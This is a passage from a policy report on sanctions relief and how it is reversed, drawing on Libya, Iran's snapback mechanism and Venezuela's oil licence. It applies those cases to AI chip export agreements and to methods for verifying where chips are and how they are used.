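The contract gave the United States eight months to take the second and third steps. If the United States missed the deadline, Libya would owe the families only another $1 million per victim. The families therefore had a strong financial reason to want US sanctions lifted, and some resented being used in this way.

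Libya agreed to extend the deadline, which saved the second payment. But its removal from the terrorism list stalled, partly because of allegations that Libyan agents had plotted to kill Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia. When the extended deadline passed, Libya withdrew the remaining money. Washington took Libya off the list in June 2006, but Libya did not pay because the contract no longer required it to. The families received the last $2 million in 2008, after Libya paid $1.5 billion into a fund that settled all outstanding American claims against it.

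Paying in installments worked well as long as the next event was close. But the US government controlled the last two events and had not signed the contract, so it could miss the deadline without breaking any promise, and the families bore the loss.

### Disarmament first, relief afterwards

Libyan envoys approached British officials about weapons in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

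Libya then moved very quickly. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts and missile guidance systems. In March a ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes, and an aircraft carried highly enriched reactor fuel back to Russia, which had supplied it. American and British teams removed much of the material, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear items. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched Libya destroy more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs.

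American relief came in four main steps:

- In February 2004 the United States lifted its ban on travel to Libya.
- In April it allowed most trade and investment.
- In September President Bush signed Executive Order 13357, which ended the national emergency declared in 1986 and released about $1.3 billion in frozen assets.
- In June 2006 the United States removed Libya from the terrorism list. The law required the president to give Congress 45 days' notice and certify that Libya had not supported terrorism for six months.

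Most of Libya's nuclear equipment had left the country within three months of the announcement, but the last major piece of relief took thirty months. The terrorism listing had its own legal conditions, which giving up centrifuges did not satisfy, but to the Libyan government the delay looked like slowness in delivering relief it had already earned.

Muammar Gaddafi complained for years that the West had rewarded him poorly. In November 2009 Libya acted on this complaint by stopping a Russian aircraft from collecting its last highly enriched uranium, one of the few things it still had to withhold. The uranium, about five kilograms in spent fuel, stayed in seven casks at a lightly guarded site for around a month. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told American diplomats that Libya was fed up with the slow pace of relations. The fuel left in December.

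### 2011 and the lesson North Korea drew

Protests against Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011, and his forces fired on them. On 25 February President Obama signed Executive Order 13566, which declared a new national emergency and froze the Libyan government's property. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo and its own asset freeze the next day in Resolution 1970. Resolution 1973 of 17 March authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and air strikes began two days later. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

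The United States imposed new sanctions on Libya about ten days after the first protests, even though it had terminated its old ones in 2004 and termination is supposed to be the hardest form of relief to reverse. Under US emergency law, a president needs only to sign an order to impose sanctions. The Treasury blocked at least $30 billion within days, over twenty times what Bush had released from the old freeze, because Libya had put much of its oil income into American institutions once it was allowed to.

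On 22 March, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman described Libya's disarmament as a trick in which Washington had offered better relations and security, waited for Libya to disarm, and then attacked. State media repeated the argument after a nuclear test in January 2016. In 2018 the US national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning fast and complete disarmament before any relief. The remark angered North Korean officials and nearly ended plans for that year's summit.

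The usual reply is that the intervention was unrelated to the weapons agreement. In the 2003 bargain, Libya gave up its weapons programmes in exchange for better relations, and no public part of the bargain protected Gaddafi from the consequences of shooting protesters. It is also unclear whether the nuclear programme would have saved him. In 2003 Libya had only a few assembled centrifuges and was probably years from a bomb. It still had about half of its declared mustard gas in 2011, which did not deter the intervention. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device in 2006, well before the intervention, so Libya's experience at most confirmed a choice North Korea had already made.

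This reply is right about what Washington promised, but it is less convincing as advice to a target. A government that gives up a weapons programme loses whatever protection the programme might have offered in every future dispute, including disputes that the agreement never mentions. Its leaders will care more about that loss than about what justified the air strikes. A sender can't promise to ignore everything a target might do, but it can state in the agreement which other kinds of conduct would end the relief. If Libya's agreement had done this, Gaddafi would have known in 2003 that better relations depended on more than giving up his weapons programme, though he might still have fired on the protesters.

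### The two cases compared

| | Vietnam | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | The two sides took turns, usually with Vietnam first | Libya did most of its part in three months, then waited |
| Size of steps | Many small ones, over 25 years | A few large ones, over two and a half years |
| Observability of conditions | High for events in Cambodia, low for missing soldiers | High for equipment handed over, lower for what Libya kept |
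| Ability to reverse: sender | Yearly until 2006 under the trade waiver | About ten days in 2011, through new sanctions |
| Ability to reverse: target | Could slow its searches at any time | Could not get the equipment back |

Taking turns protected both Vietnam and the United States, because neither had to concede much before the other responded, but it was slow. If Libya's centrifuges had been close to producing material for a bomb, U.S. officials would not have wanted to spend fifteen years removing them. It made sense to remove Libya's nuclear equipment quickly, but the rewards could have come sooner too. For instance, the United States could have said at the start which sanctions would end with disarmament and which depended on terrorism.

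The inspections in Libya were among the most thorough any country has accepted, but they missed several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Gaddafi had never declared the shells, and the new government found them after he fell. Washington had the same problem with the stored remains in Hanoi. Unless the sender knows the original total, it can learn little about what the target has kept by counting what the target hands over.

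### What carries over to compute

The conditional contracts of 1992 would suit chips well. A sender could let its companies take orders, design data centres and train staff in the target country, and ship the chips only after the target had met the next condition. If the agreement failed before then, the target would have some data centre buildings without the chips to fill them. The sender would have to exclude detailed engineering help, since it cannot take back know-how.

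Yearly renewal carries over less easily to chip sales. Each time the Vietnam waiver came up for renewal, all of the following year's favourable trade was at stake. Suppose a sender sells 100,000 chips in four yearly batches of 25,000 and reviews the target's conduct before each one. At the first review after a delivery, the target has 25,000 chips and the sender can withhold 75,000. By the last review, the target has 75,000 and the sender can withhold only 25,000. With each batch, the target has less reason to comply and could do more damage by breaking the agreement. Leasing the 100,000 chips for a year at a time would put all of them at stake at every renewal, as the waiver did with trade.

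The United States could freeze so much of Libya's wealth in 2011 because American institutions held it. A sender can similarly cut off access to computing power in data centres on its own territory, and the more a target comes to use that computing power, the more it stands to lose.

The largest difference is which side makes the irreversible concession. Libya handed over equipment it could not recover and received relief that Washington could withdraw. A sender that sells chips in return for a promise not to train certain models is in Libya's position, because it cannot recover the chips, while the target can break its promise at any time. Having the target deliver first worked for Washington in Libya, but it is not possible when the target has nothing physical to deliver. The sender would have to deliver chips in small amounts, rent them out, or ask for something else that the target cannot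 easily take back.

Restraint is also harder to observe than disarmament. An inspector can count centrifuges, seal them and watch them leave on a ship. A developer that has agreed not to train a model above a certain size hands over nothing, and its chips look the same whatever they are computing. Even the number of chips is uncertain when smugglers supply some of them. Inspectors had a similar problem when Libya gave up drawings for a nuclear weapon, because they could seal the papers but could not rule out copies elsewhere. It would be at least as hard to confirm that a developer had kept a promise to delete a trained model.

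Conditions in a compute agreement should therefore resemble the Cambodian events in the roadmap more than the "progress" on missing soldiers. For example, if the condition is that the target opens five named data centres to inspectors by 1 June, both governments can check whether it has been met. If the condition were that the target "is developing AI responsibly", the sender would decide each time whether it had been met, and the target would have to guess what was required.

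Payments in escrow could work alongside such conditions. A cloud customer might deposit a sum and get part of it back after each period in which it kept to the agreed uses. Each release should depend on a fact that an agreed inspector can confirm, such as a completed audit. If it depended on a decision by a government that had not signed the contract, the customer could lose its deposit through no fault of its own, as the Lockerbie families lost their last payment.

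## Restoring restrictions by default: Iran and Venezuela

The UN Security Council could have restored its suspended sanctions on Libya only by taking a new decision, and it never did. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem. If one of the parties complained that Iran was breaking its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States used a simpler method for Venezuela in October 2023, issuing an oil licence that expired after six months.

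### Nuclear limits in exchange for relief

Iran concluded the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It limited Iran's uranium enrichment because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. In the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), Iran agreed to run at most 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% needed for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It would also stop enrichment at its Fordow site, rebuild a reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

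In return Iran received three kinds of relief, which differed in how easily they could be undone.

| Source of relief | Main restrictions covered | Form of relief | How the restrictions could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Resolutions of 2006 to 2010 on nuclear work, missiles and arms | Termination, with a built-in way back; limits on arms and missiles stayed for five and eight years | Snapback |
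| European Union | Oil imports, banking, insurance, shipping | Termination | A new EU decision |
| United States | Penalties on trade in Iranian oil and on dealings with Iranian banks | Mostly waivers, which the president had to keep renewing | A decision by the president alone |

The main sanctions relief took effect in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first nuclear steps, so Iran did not have to wait for relief as Libya had. Iran also kept the option of reversing its concessions. It stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, and it stated on the record that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

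### Turning the veto round

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Under the usual rules, Western governments that caught Iran cheating would have had to propose new sanctions, which Russia or China could have blocked. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that the negotiators designed snapback to avoid such a veto.

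The procedure stands in Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015. The full text appears in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It has four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
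3. The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint.
4. If the resolution passes, relief continues. If it does not, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The Council votes on continuing relief, so a veto has the opposite of its usual effect.

| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before the Council | Impose sanctions | Continue relief |
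| One permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council decides nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The complaining state can stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the issue is settled, which gives the target a reason to negotiate until the deadline. But nobody has to establish that a breach took place. One government's belief that it did is enough to start the process, and if that government has a veto, it can make sure the sanctions return. Restoration is therefore very hard to block, but the other governments that have to apply the sanctions may think the complaint unjustified.

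### Eighty-nine days

The agreement also set deadlines for the steps before a complaint reached the Council. If the IAEA suspected hidden work at an undeclared site, it first asked Iran to explain, a step with no fixed time limit. The longest route from a request for access to restored sanctions ran as follows.

| Stage | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA and Iran try to agree on access | 14 | 14 |
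| The Joint Commission, a committee of the parties, advises on a solution | 7 | 21 |
| Iran carries it out | 3 | 24 |
| If Iran refuses, the Joint Commission considers a complaint | 15 | 39 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 | 54 |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 59 |
| The Security Council procedure | 30 | 89 |

The parties could extend the two 15-day stages only by consensus. For access to sites, the negotiators also avoided a veto, by letting five of the Joint Commission's eight members decide what Iran had to do. The United States, the three European states and the EU together had five votes. After the United States left the deal, the remaining Western members had only four of the five votes they needed.

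Eighty-nine days is long enough for a serious training run, and is almost the same as the 90 days that the US rule of November 2026 gives existing data centres. Uranium work leaves traces that inspectors can often find weeks later, so a 24-day wait for access was more tolerable than it would be at a data centre, where a developer could finish a run and delete the files.

Firms that did business with Iran under the deal also wanted protection if sanctions came back. Under paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231, restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, provided the work is consistent with both the agreement and the old resolutions. A company that had contracted to supply something the old resolutions banned could therefore expect no punishment for past deliveries, but could hardly rely on the clause to keep delivering. The same distinction would suit chip restrictions.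 If a sender protected every signed contract in full, a target that expected the restriction to return would order several years' supply in advance, and deliveries would continue long after it did. Protecting only payments and completed shipments would spare honest traders most of their losses without encouraging such stockpiling.

### The withdrawal of 2018 and the failed attempt of 2020

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He did not need the Security Council to restore sanctions, because the most valuable relief consisted of American waivers. Firms had 90 or 180 days, depending on the sector, to end their business with Iran. The penalties applied to both foreign and American companies and, according to Davenport, ended nearly all the trade the agreement had allowed.

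Iran had no equivalent of snapback. As a party to the deal, it could complain to the Council, but a complaint could only trigger a vote on whether to restore sanctions against Iran. Its one real remedy was to stop complying. Iran waited a year and then, from mid-2019, exceeded one limit after another, starting with the size of its stockpile and then the level of enrichment. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). If a procedure provides penalties only for the target's breaches, the target is left to respond to the sender's breaches by doing what the deal was meant to prevent. In a compute agreement, that could mean resuming a type of training the target had promised to avoid.

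In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback to stop the UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring that October. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and the resolution has no provision for removing a state that leaves the deal, so Washington argued that it still had the right to complain. Most Council members held that the United States was no longer a participant because it had announced the end of its participation, and the Council's president declined to act on the complaint. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government applied them, and the embargo expired.

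The objection was sound in substance. If the American reading were right, a party could break an agreement and then use the agreement's penalty clause against the side that had kept it longer. But the drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence on what a state loses by leaving.

### The date that forced a decision

Resolution 2231 was also set to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. The Council would then close the Iranian nuclear file, and states would lose the right to use snapback. Inaction would therefore make the relief permanent if no state complained before that date, whereas after a complaint it would bring the sanctions back.

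Britain, France and Germany had tolerated Iran's breaches for years. They opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the matter to the Security Council. While their power to restore sanctions was far from expiring, they lost little by waiting, because they could complain the following month instead. Suppose they saw a 40% chance of wanting the sanctions back within two years. In 2022 they could wait and see. By September 2025 they had to decide on that estimate alone, because once the power expired, new sanctions would face Russian and Chinese vetoes. The procedure took 30 days, so they had to complain by about 17 September, and Russia was due to chair the Council in October.

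Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In August the Europeans offered to extend the snapback deadline by six months if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most urgent transparency concerns. Iran did not meet these conditions, and on 28 August the Europeans sent their complaint. Russia and China objected that the Europeans had skipped stages of the dispute procedure.

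When the Council voted on 19 September, only four members supported continuing the relief. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members did not need their vetoes. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay for six months won four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, more than six years after Iran first exceeded a limit. Governments took almost all of that time to decide, and the Council's procedure took 30 days.

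### Sanctions in law and in practice

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia said at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had nothing left to discuss. France replied that snapback had restored the old resolutions three weeks before that date. The text of Resolution 2231 supports France if the European complaint was valid, because paragraph 9 cancels the expiry once the old sanctions apply again. Russia calls the complaint illegal, and no court or neutral body is responsible for settling the dispute.

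The restored resolutions provide for a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but neither has worked properly. Council members must agree on the experts by consensus, so the panel had no members throughout its first year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 10 September 2026, Russia and China again rejected the committee's legitimacy, which effectively blocked its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The same week, the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years.

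On 17 September, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The 2015 drafters had arranged for a veto to restore the sanctions rather than block them, but they had not protected the monitoring in the same way. The panel's mandate needed regular renewal by an ordinary resolution, so Russia and China could end it even though they had been unable to stop the sanctions.

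The United States has since looked for a substitute outside the Council's control, and by 1 October it was pushing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). A recent model is the team that a group of governments set up after Russia ended the UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China will probably find the team easier to dismiss than a UN panel.

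The effect of the restored sanctions depended on who had to apply them. The EU reinstated its own measures within days, including the ban on Iranian oil imports. Davenport had expected the UN measures to have little economic effect because American penalties had already driven most business away, and she had warned that Russia and China might not enforce them. The UN Security Council can require every state to apply sanctions but has little power to make a reluctant state comply. A compute agreement among several supplier countries would have the same weakness.

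The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Pakistan announced a peace agreement on 14 June, but the ceasefire broke down two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In between, on 17 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. It provides for 60 days of nuclear talks and a waiver letting Iran sell oil during them, according to Axios' *READ* (2026), a transcript of the text as an American official read it to reporters. A final deal would end all sanctions on Iran, including the Security Council resolutions, according to Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief* (2026). Iran signed the memorandum even though it considers the UN measures to have lapsed already. By mid-September, a month after the 60 days would have run out, the war was at a stalemate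 and Washington was penalising digital currency networks that it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions.

The legal dispute has continued at each Council meeting, and in December, more than fourteen months after the sanctions returned, the Council still could not agree on whether Iran belonged on its agenda. Russia and China objected when the Council discussed the IAEA's referral in late October, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. On 7 December the Council heard a briefing on the Secretary-General's latest report, which covers June to December and includes a summary of the IAEA's work in Iran, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). PressTV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy ambassador said the report and the briefing had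 no legal basis, and thanked Russia and China for opposing the meeting.

### Did snapback hasten the breakdown?

The day after the Europeans triggered snapback, Davenport argued against the decision. She thought pressure works best when the target has a believable way out, and she saw little sign of one. The United States did not seem to regard talks as urgent, and Iran had little reason to trust a country that had bombed it two months earlier. Both sides had 30 days from the complaint to settle a dispute that had grown for six years. She also expected Iran to retaliate, perhaps by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the worst case, she thought renewed conflict was likely, and war did begin five months after the sanctions returned.

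Snapback also restored either all of the earlier UN resolutions or none, so the Europeans could not use it to impose a smaller penalty, such as the arms embargo alone. Those resolutions required Iran to suspend enrichment completely, while the 2015 agreement had allowed enrichment up to 3.67%. Restoring them therefore placed stricter limits on Iran than the deal it had broken, and removed the legal basis for much of that deal. This probably helps explain why the Europeans waited so long, since few governments want to carry out a threat that ends the agreement it protects.

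But the Europeans would have permanently lost the option to restore sanctions if they had not used it. Russia and China had not condemned Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors, so a new sanctions resolution had little chance of passing. The restored sanctions have no end date, so a future agreement can offer to lift them, as the June memorandum did. Most of the damage came before August 2025: the United States had left the deal seven years earlier, Iran had accumulated uranium close to weapons grade, and the bombing in June 2025 had ended inspections at the main sites.

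Snapback is therefore hard to blame for the war, though the complaint may have made a settlement that autumn less likely. The Europeans kept a legal position and a bargaining chip but gained little immediate pressure. The fixed end date seems to have done more harm than the procedure. It meant the Europeans had to choose in one particular month, which Iran had known about for ten years. If the deadline had been extended automatically whenever inspectors reported a serious unresolved problem, the Europeans could have kept the threat of snapback available while talks continued.

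### Venezuela's six-month licence

The United States had barred most dealings with Venezuela's state oil company since 2019. On 17 October 2023 the government of Nicolás Maduro and the main opposition alliance signed an agreement in Barbados on terms for a presidential election the following year. The next day the US Treasury issued General License 44, which allowed nearly all business with Venezuela's oil and gas industry until 18 April 2024. A second licence allowed dealings with the state gold-mining company.

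In return, Washington said it expected Venezuela by the end of November to set out a process for letting banned opposition candidates run and to begin freeing political prisoners and detained Americans. Venezuela partly complied in December, when it released ten Americans and about twenty Venezuelan prisoners in exchange for an ally of Maduro whom the United States was holding. But in January 2024 its supreme court upheld a ban on María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary.

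The United States responded within days. It revoked the gold licence, gave firms about two weeks to finish existing business, and warned that it would not renew the oil licence without progress. Maduro therefore took a small loss at once and had eleven weeks to avoid a larger one. In March the Venezuelan authorities also kept Machado's chosen substitute off the ballot. On 17 April, the day before the oil licence expired, the Treasury replaced it with one that let firms wind down existing transactions until 31 May but not start new business.

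No foreign government could have blocked any of this, because the United States was lifting and restoring its own sanctions. The default also favoured Washington, which could restore the oil sanctions on Venezuela by declining to renew a licence, whereas the Europeans had to complain by a deadline or lose their sanctions on Iran. A sender in Washington's position only has to judge that the target has not done enough, without proving a breach or explaining a new measure. As with the stay of the Affiliates Rule, the end date was public from the start, and companies planned around it. Six months is long enough to sell oil from storage and collect old debts, but few firms will drill a well on a licence that may end before the oil flows. Venezuela therefore gained less from the licence than it would have from an open-ended one, and had less to lose when the licence lapsed.

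Exceptions weakened the penalty further. The American company Chevron kept the licence it had held since November 2022. The Treasury also invited other firms to apply individually and approved several, including Repsol of Spain and Reliance of India. These licences protected companies that had invested in Venezuela and let Washington limit the effect on oil supplies in an election year, but they also allowed much of the trade to continue. Venezuela's oil exports rose in 2024, despite the return of the general ban.

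On 28 July 2024 the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, while the opposition released copies of tally sheets showing that its candidate had won by a wide margin. The licence had helped to free prisoners and perhaps to secure an election in which a real opponent could stand. It did not persuade Maduro to accept defeat, and no oil licence was likely to, given what he stood to lose with the presidency. (American forces captured him in January 2026, and Washington soon began to ease the oil sanctions again.)

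### Choosing the default for computing power

The two cases differ mainly in who has to act, and when.

| | Iran, UN sanctions | Venezuela, oil licence |
|---|---|---|
| What restored the restriction | A complaint, then 30 days without a vote to continue relief | The end date |
| Result if nobody acted by the final deadline | Relief became permanent | The restriction returned |
| Who could block restoration | Nobody, once a valid complaint was in | Nobody outside the US government |
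| Protection for existing business | Past deals safe; future deliveries doubtful | Six weeks to wind down |
| Main weakness | Enforcement depended on states that rejected the complaint | Short relief was worth less, and exceptions softened its loss |

A lapsing licence suits rented compute better than chips, which would keep running after the end date. Even for rented compute, a Venezuelan timetable would be generous. From 18 October 2023 to 31 May 2024 is 226 days. With 100,000 H200-class chips at 40% utilisation, a customer could perform

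100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 226 × 86,400 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations,

about one and a half times the outside estimate for training Grok 4. The last six weeks alone would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁶, or four runs the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. A sender could reduce this by copying the Treasury's distinction between old and new business. During a wind-down, customers could retrieve their data and keep serving existing users, but they could not start a training run or continue one above an agreed size.

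Every renewal of a short licence is also a chance for relief to lapse by accident. A government that must decide twice a year will sometimes fail to renew because of an unrelated quarrel or a distracted minister, and a target that has seen this happen will trust the next licence less. Snapback avoids this because relief continues until someone complains. If the sender combines snapback with an end date, the right to complain should last at least as long as the chips it has supplied stay useful. If chips stay useful for frontier training for about four years, a sender that sold its last batch in 2027 and lost its snapback right in 2028 would leave the target about three years in which it could break the agreement without facing the agreed penalty.

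## Checking that the conditions are kept

Snapback and expiring licences depend on somebody noticing when the target breaks the agreement. Inspectors in Iran could measure a stockpile of uranium, but computing power leaves much less to measure. A sender that relaxes its controls may need to know four things about how the target uses its computing power.

| Question | Evidence available | How certain it is |
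|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Reply times, inspections, serial numbers, shipping papers | Fairly high for declared chips that are running; low for chips in transit or never declared |
| Who uses them? | Company registers, customer checks by exporters and cloud firms | Medium, because front companies can pass |
| How much do they compute? | Billing records and usage logs | High at a cooperative cloud firm; low for chips the target owns |
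| Is a large training run under way? | One customer using many chips for weeks, steady power use | Low to medium, because it has to be inferred from the other evidence |

These are rough judgements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that the US government, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates how reliably each check would catch state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies, and professional smugglers. These ratings are also based on judgement rather than tests.

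### Location from reply times

A chip's reply to a message can show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number rules out a reply recorded earlier.
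3. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 km away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China. (Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious sender would use that speed, which gives 600 km and the same conclusion.)

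A fast reply can show that a chip is still in the permitted area, but a slow reply is much less informative. If the chip in Malaysia took 30 milliseconds to answer, it could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes much of southern China. But indirect cable routes, busy network equipment and the time needed to sign the number can also delay a reply, so a slow one is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

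Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes estimating the most likely position from past delays on the same network. This is more precise than using maximum distances, but it depends on the network behaving normally, which someone hiding a chip may be able to prevent.

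The check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The highest annual estimate would buy only about 370 H100s at their release price. The main gap is that a chip must be installed and online to reply, so the check cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

Nvidia has moved faster than some researchers expected. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put this kind of tracking two to four years away. Later that year, Nvidia built an optional version that customers could install themselves (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). The product, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and BIS uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc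 (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. But 100,000 is only about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Building a tool that can withstand a hostile government is also harder than building one that helps honest firms prove where their chips are.

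Reply times are better suited to checking the location of rented compute in third countries than of chips sold to the target. If the United States sold H200s to China, it would already know which country they were in, but it would want to know whether they were in the agreed data centre or in a military laboratory across town. An error of a tenth of a millisecond in the reply time shifts the estimated maximum distance between the chips and the landmark server by 10 km, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chips, on the target's territory and with its consent.

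### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the export records. They don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips, 5% of them have gone, and inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random. The chance of finding at least one chip missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 1% of the chips have been diverted, the chance of detecting it falls to about 45%. Sampling is therefore good at finding large diversions but often misses small ones. It also can't reveal chips that were never on the list, which was the problem with Libya's undeclared shells.

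Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and intrusive. They also describe a March 2026 US indictment that shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Inspectors can guard against this by switching on a sample of machines and running an identity check that each chip can pass only by using its secret key.

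Video tours cost less than visits, though the auditor has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack, to rule out recorded or AI-generated footage. A stranger idea, so far only proposed, is to ask the owner to hand in particular chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. (If that rate is typical, chips sold outright will outlast even the more optimistic estimates of their working lives.)

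The shortage of inspectors that weakened the supercomputer checks of the 1990s persists. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to end the shortage. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the work. A target might also accept a neutral auditor more readily than an American official. However, the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting these auditors.

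### Customers and usage

Exporters already ask buyers who owns them and what they want the chips for. A more thorough check would trace parent companies and major shareholders, and screen them all against the US lists of restricted parties. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on rented compute has also required data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as medium. The checks work mainly before a sale, and a well-funded buyer can get around them by setting up or acquiring a company with a plausible business. Comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business is even less effective, for the same reason.

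Cloud firms can better estimate how much computing a customer uses, because they can convert their billing records into a total number of operations once they know or assume the utilisation. If the true utilisation is 30% and the firm assumes 40%, its estimate will be a third too high, which is tolerable for an agreement that sets limits in round numbers. Customers who spread work across several providers are a bigger problem, because each firm would see only part of the total. The firms would need to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud.

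Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud firms report twice a year. That may be enough for routine export enforcement, but it is too slow for an agreement that the sender may need to end quickly. In six months, 100,000 H200-class chips at 40% utilisation can perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the outside estimate for training Grok 4, so a customer could finish such a training run before the report arrived. Monthly totals would help, and an alert as soon as a customer crosses an agreed limit would help more.

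None of these records shows directly that somebody is training a model. Training usually keeps a large group of chips busy together for weeks, while the computing load from serving users tends to rise and fall with demand. A cloud firm can see such patterns without reading the customer's data, but a large scientific simulation might look similar, and a developer could split up its training work. Some of the most dangerous uses may also need too little computing power to stand out, as Avellar and Grunewald note about weapons development. They conclude that checks on use should be one layer of enforcement and not the main safeguard against determined adversaries.

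### Licences that lapse on the chip

Unlike the checks so far, which can only tell the sender about a breach, an operating licence system built into the chip could stop it from working. A secure processor on the chip would allow full speed only while it held a valid licence, a short file that names the chip and carries the issuer's signature and an end date. When the licence lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new one. The owner could load the file from a disk, so the chip would not need a constant internet connection.

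The issuer could also limit the licence by work done instead of by date. An H200 at 40% utilisation performs

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ operations

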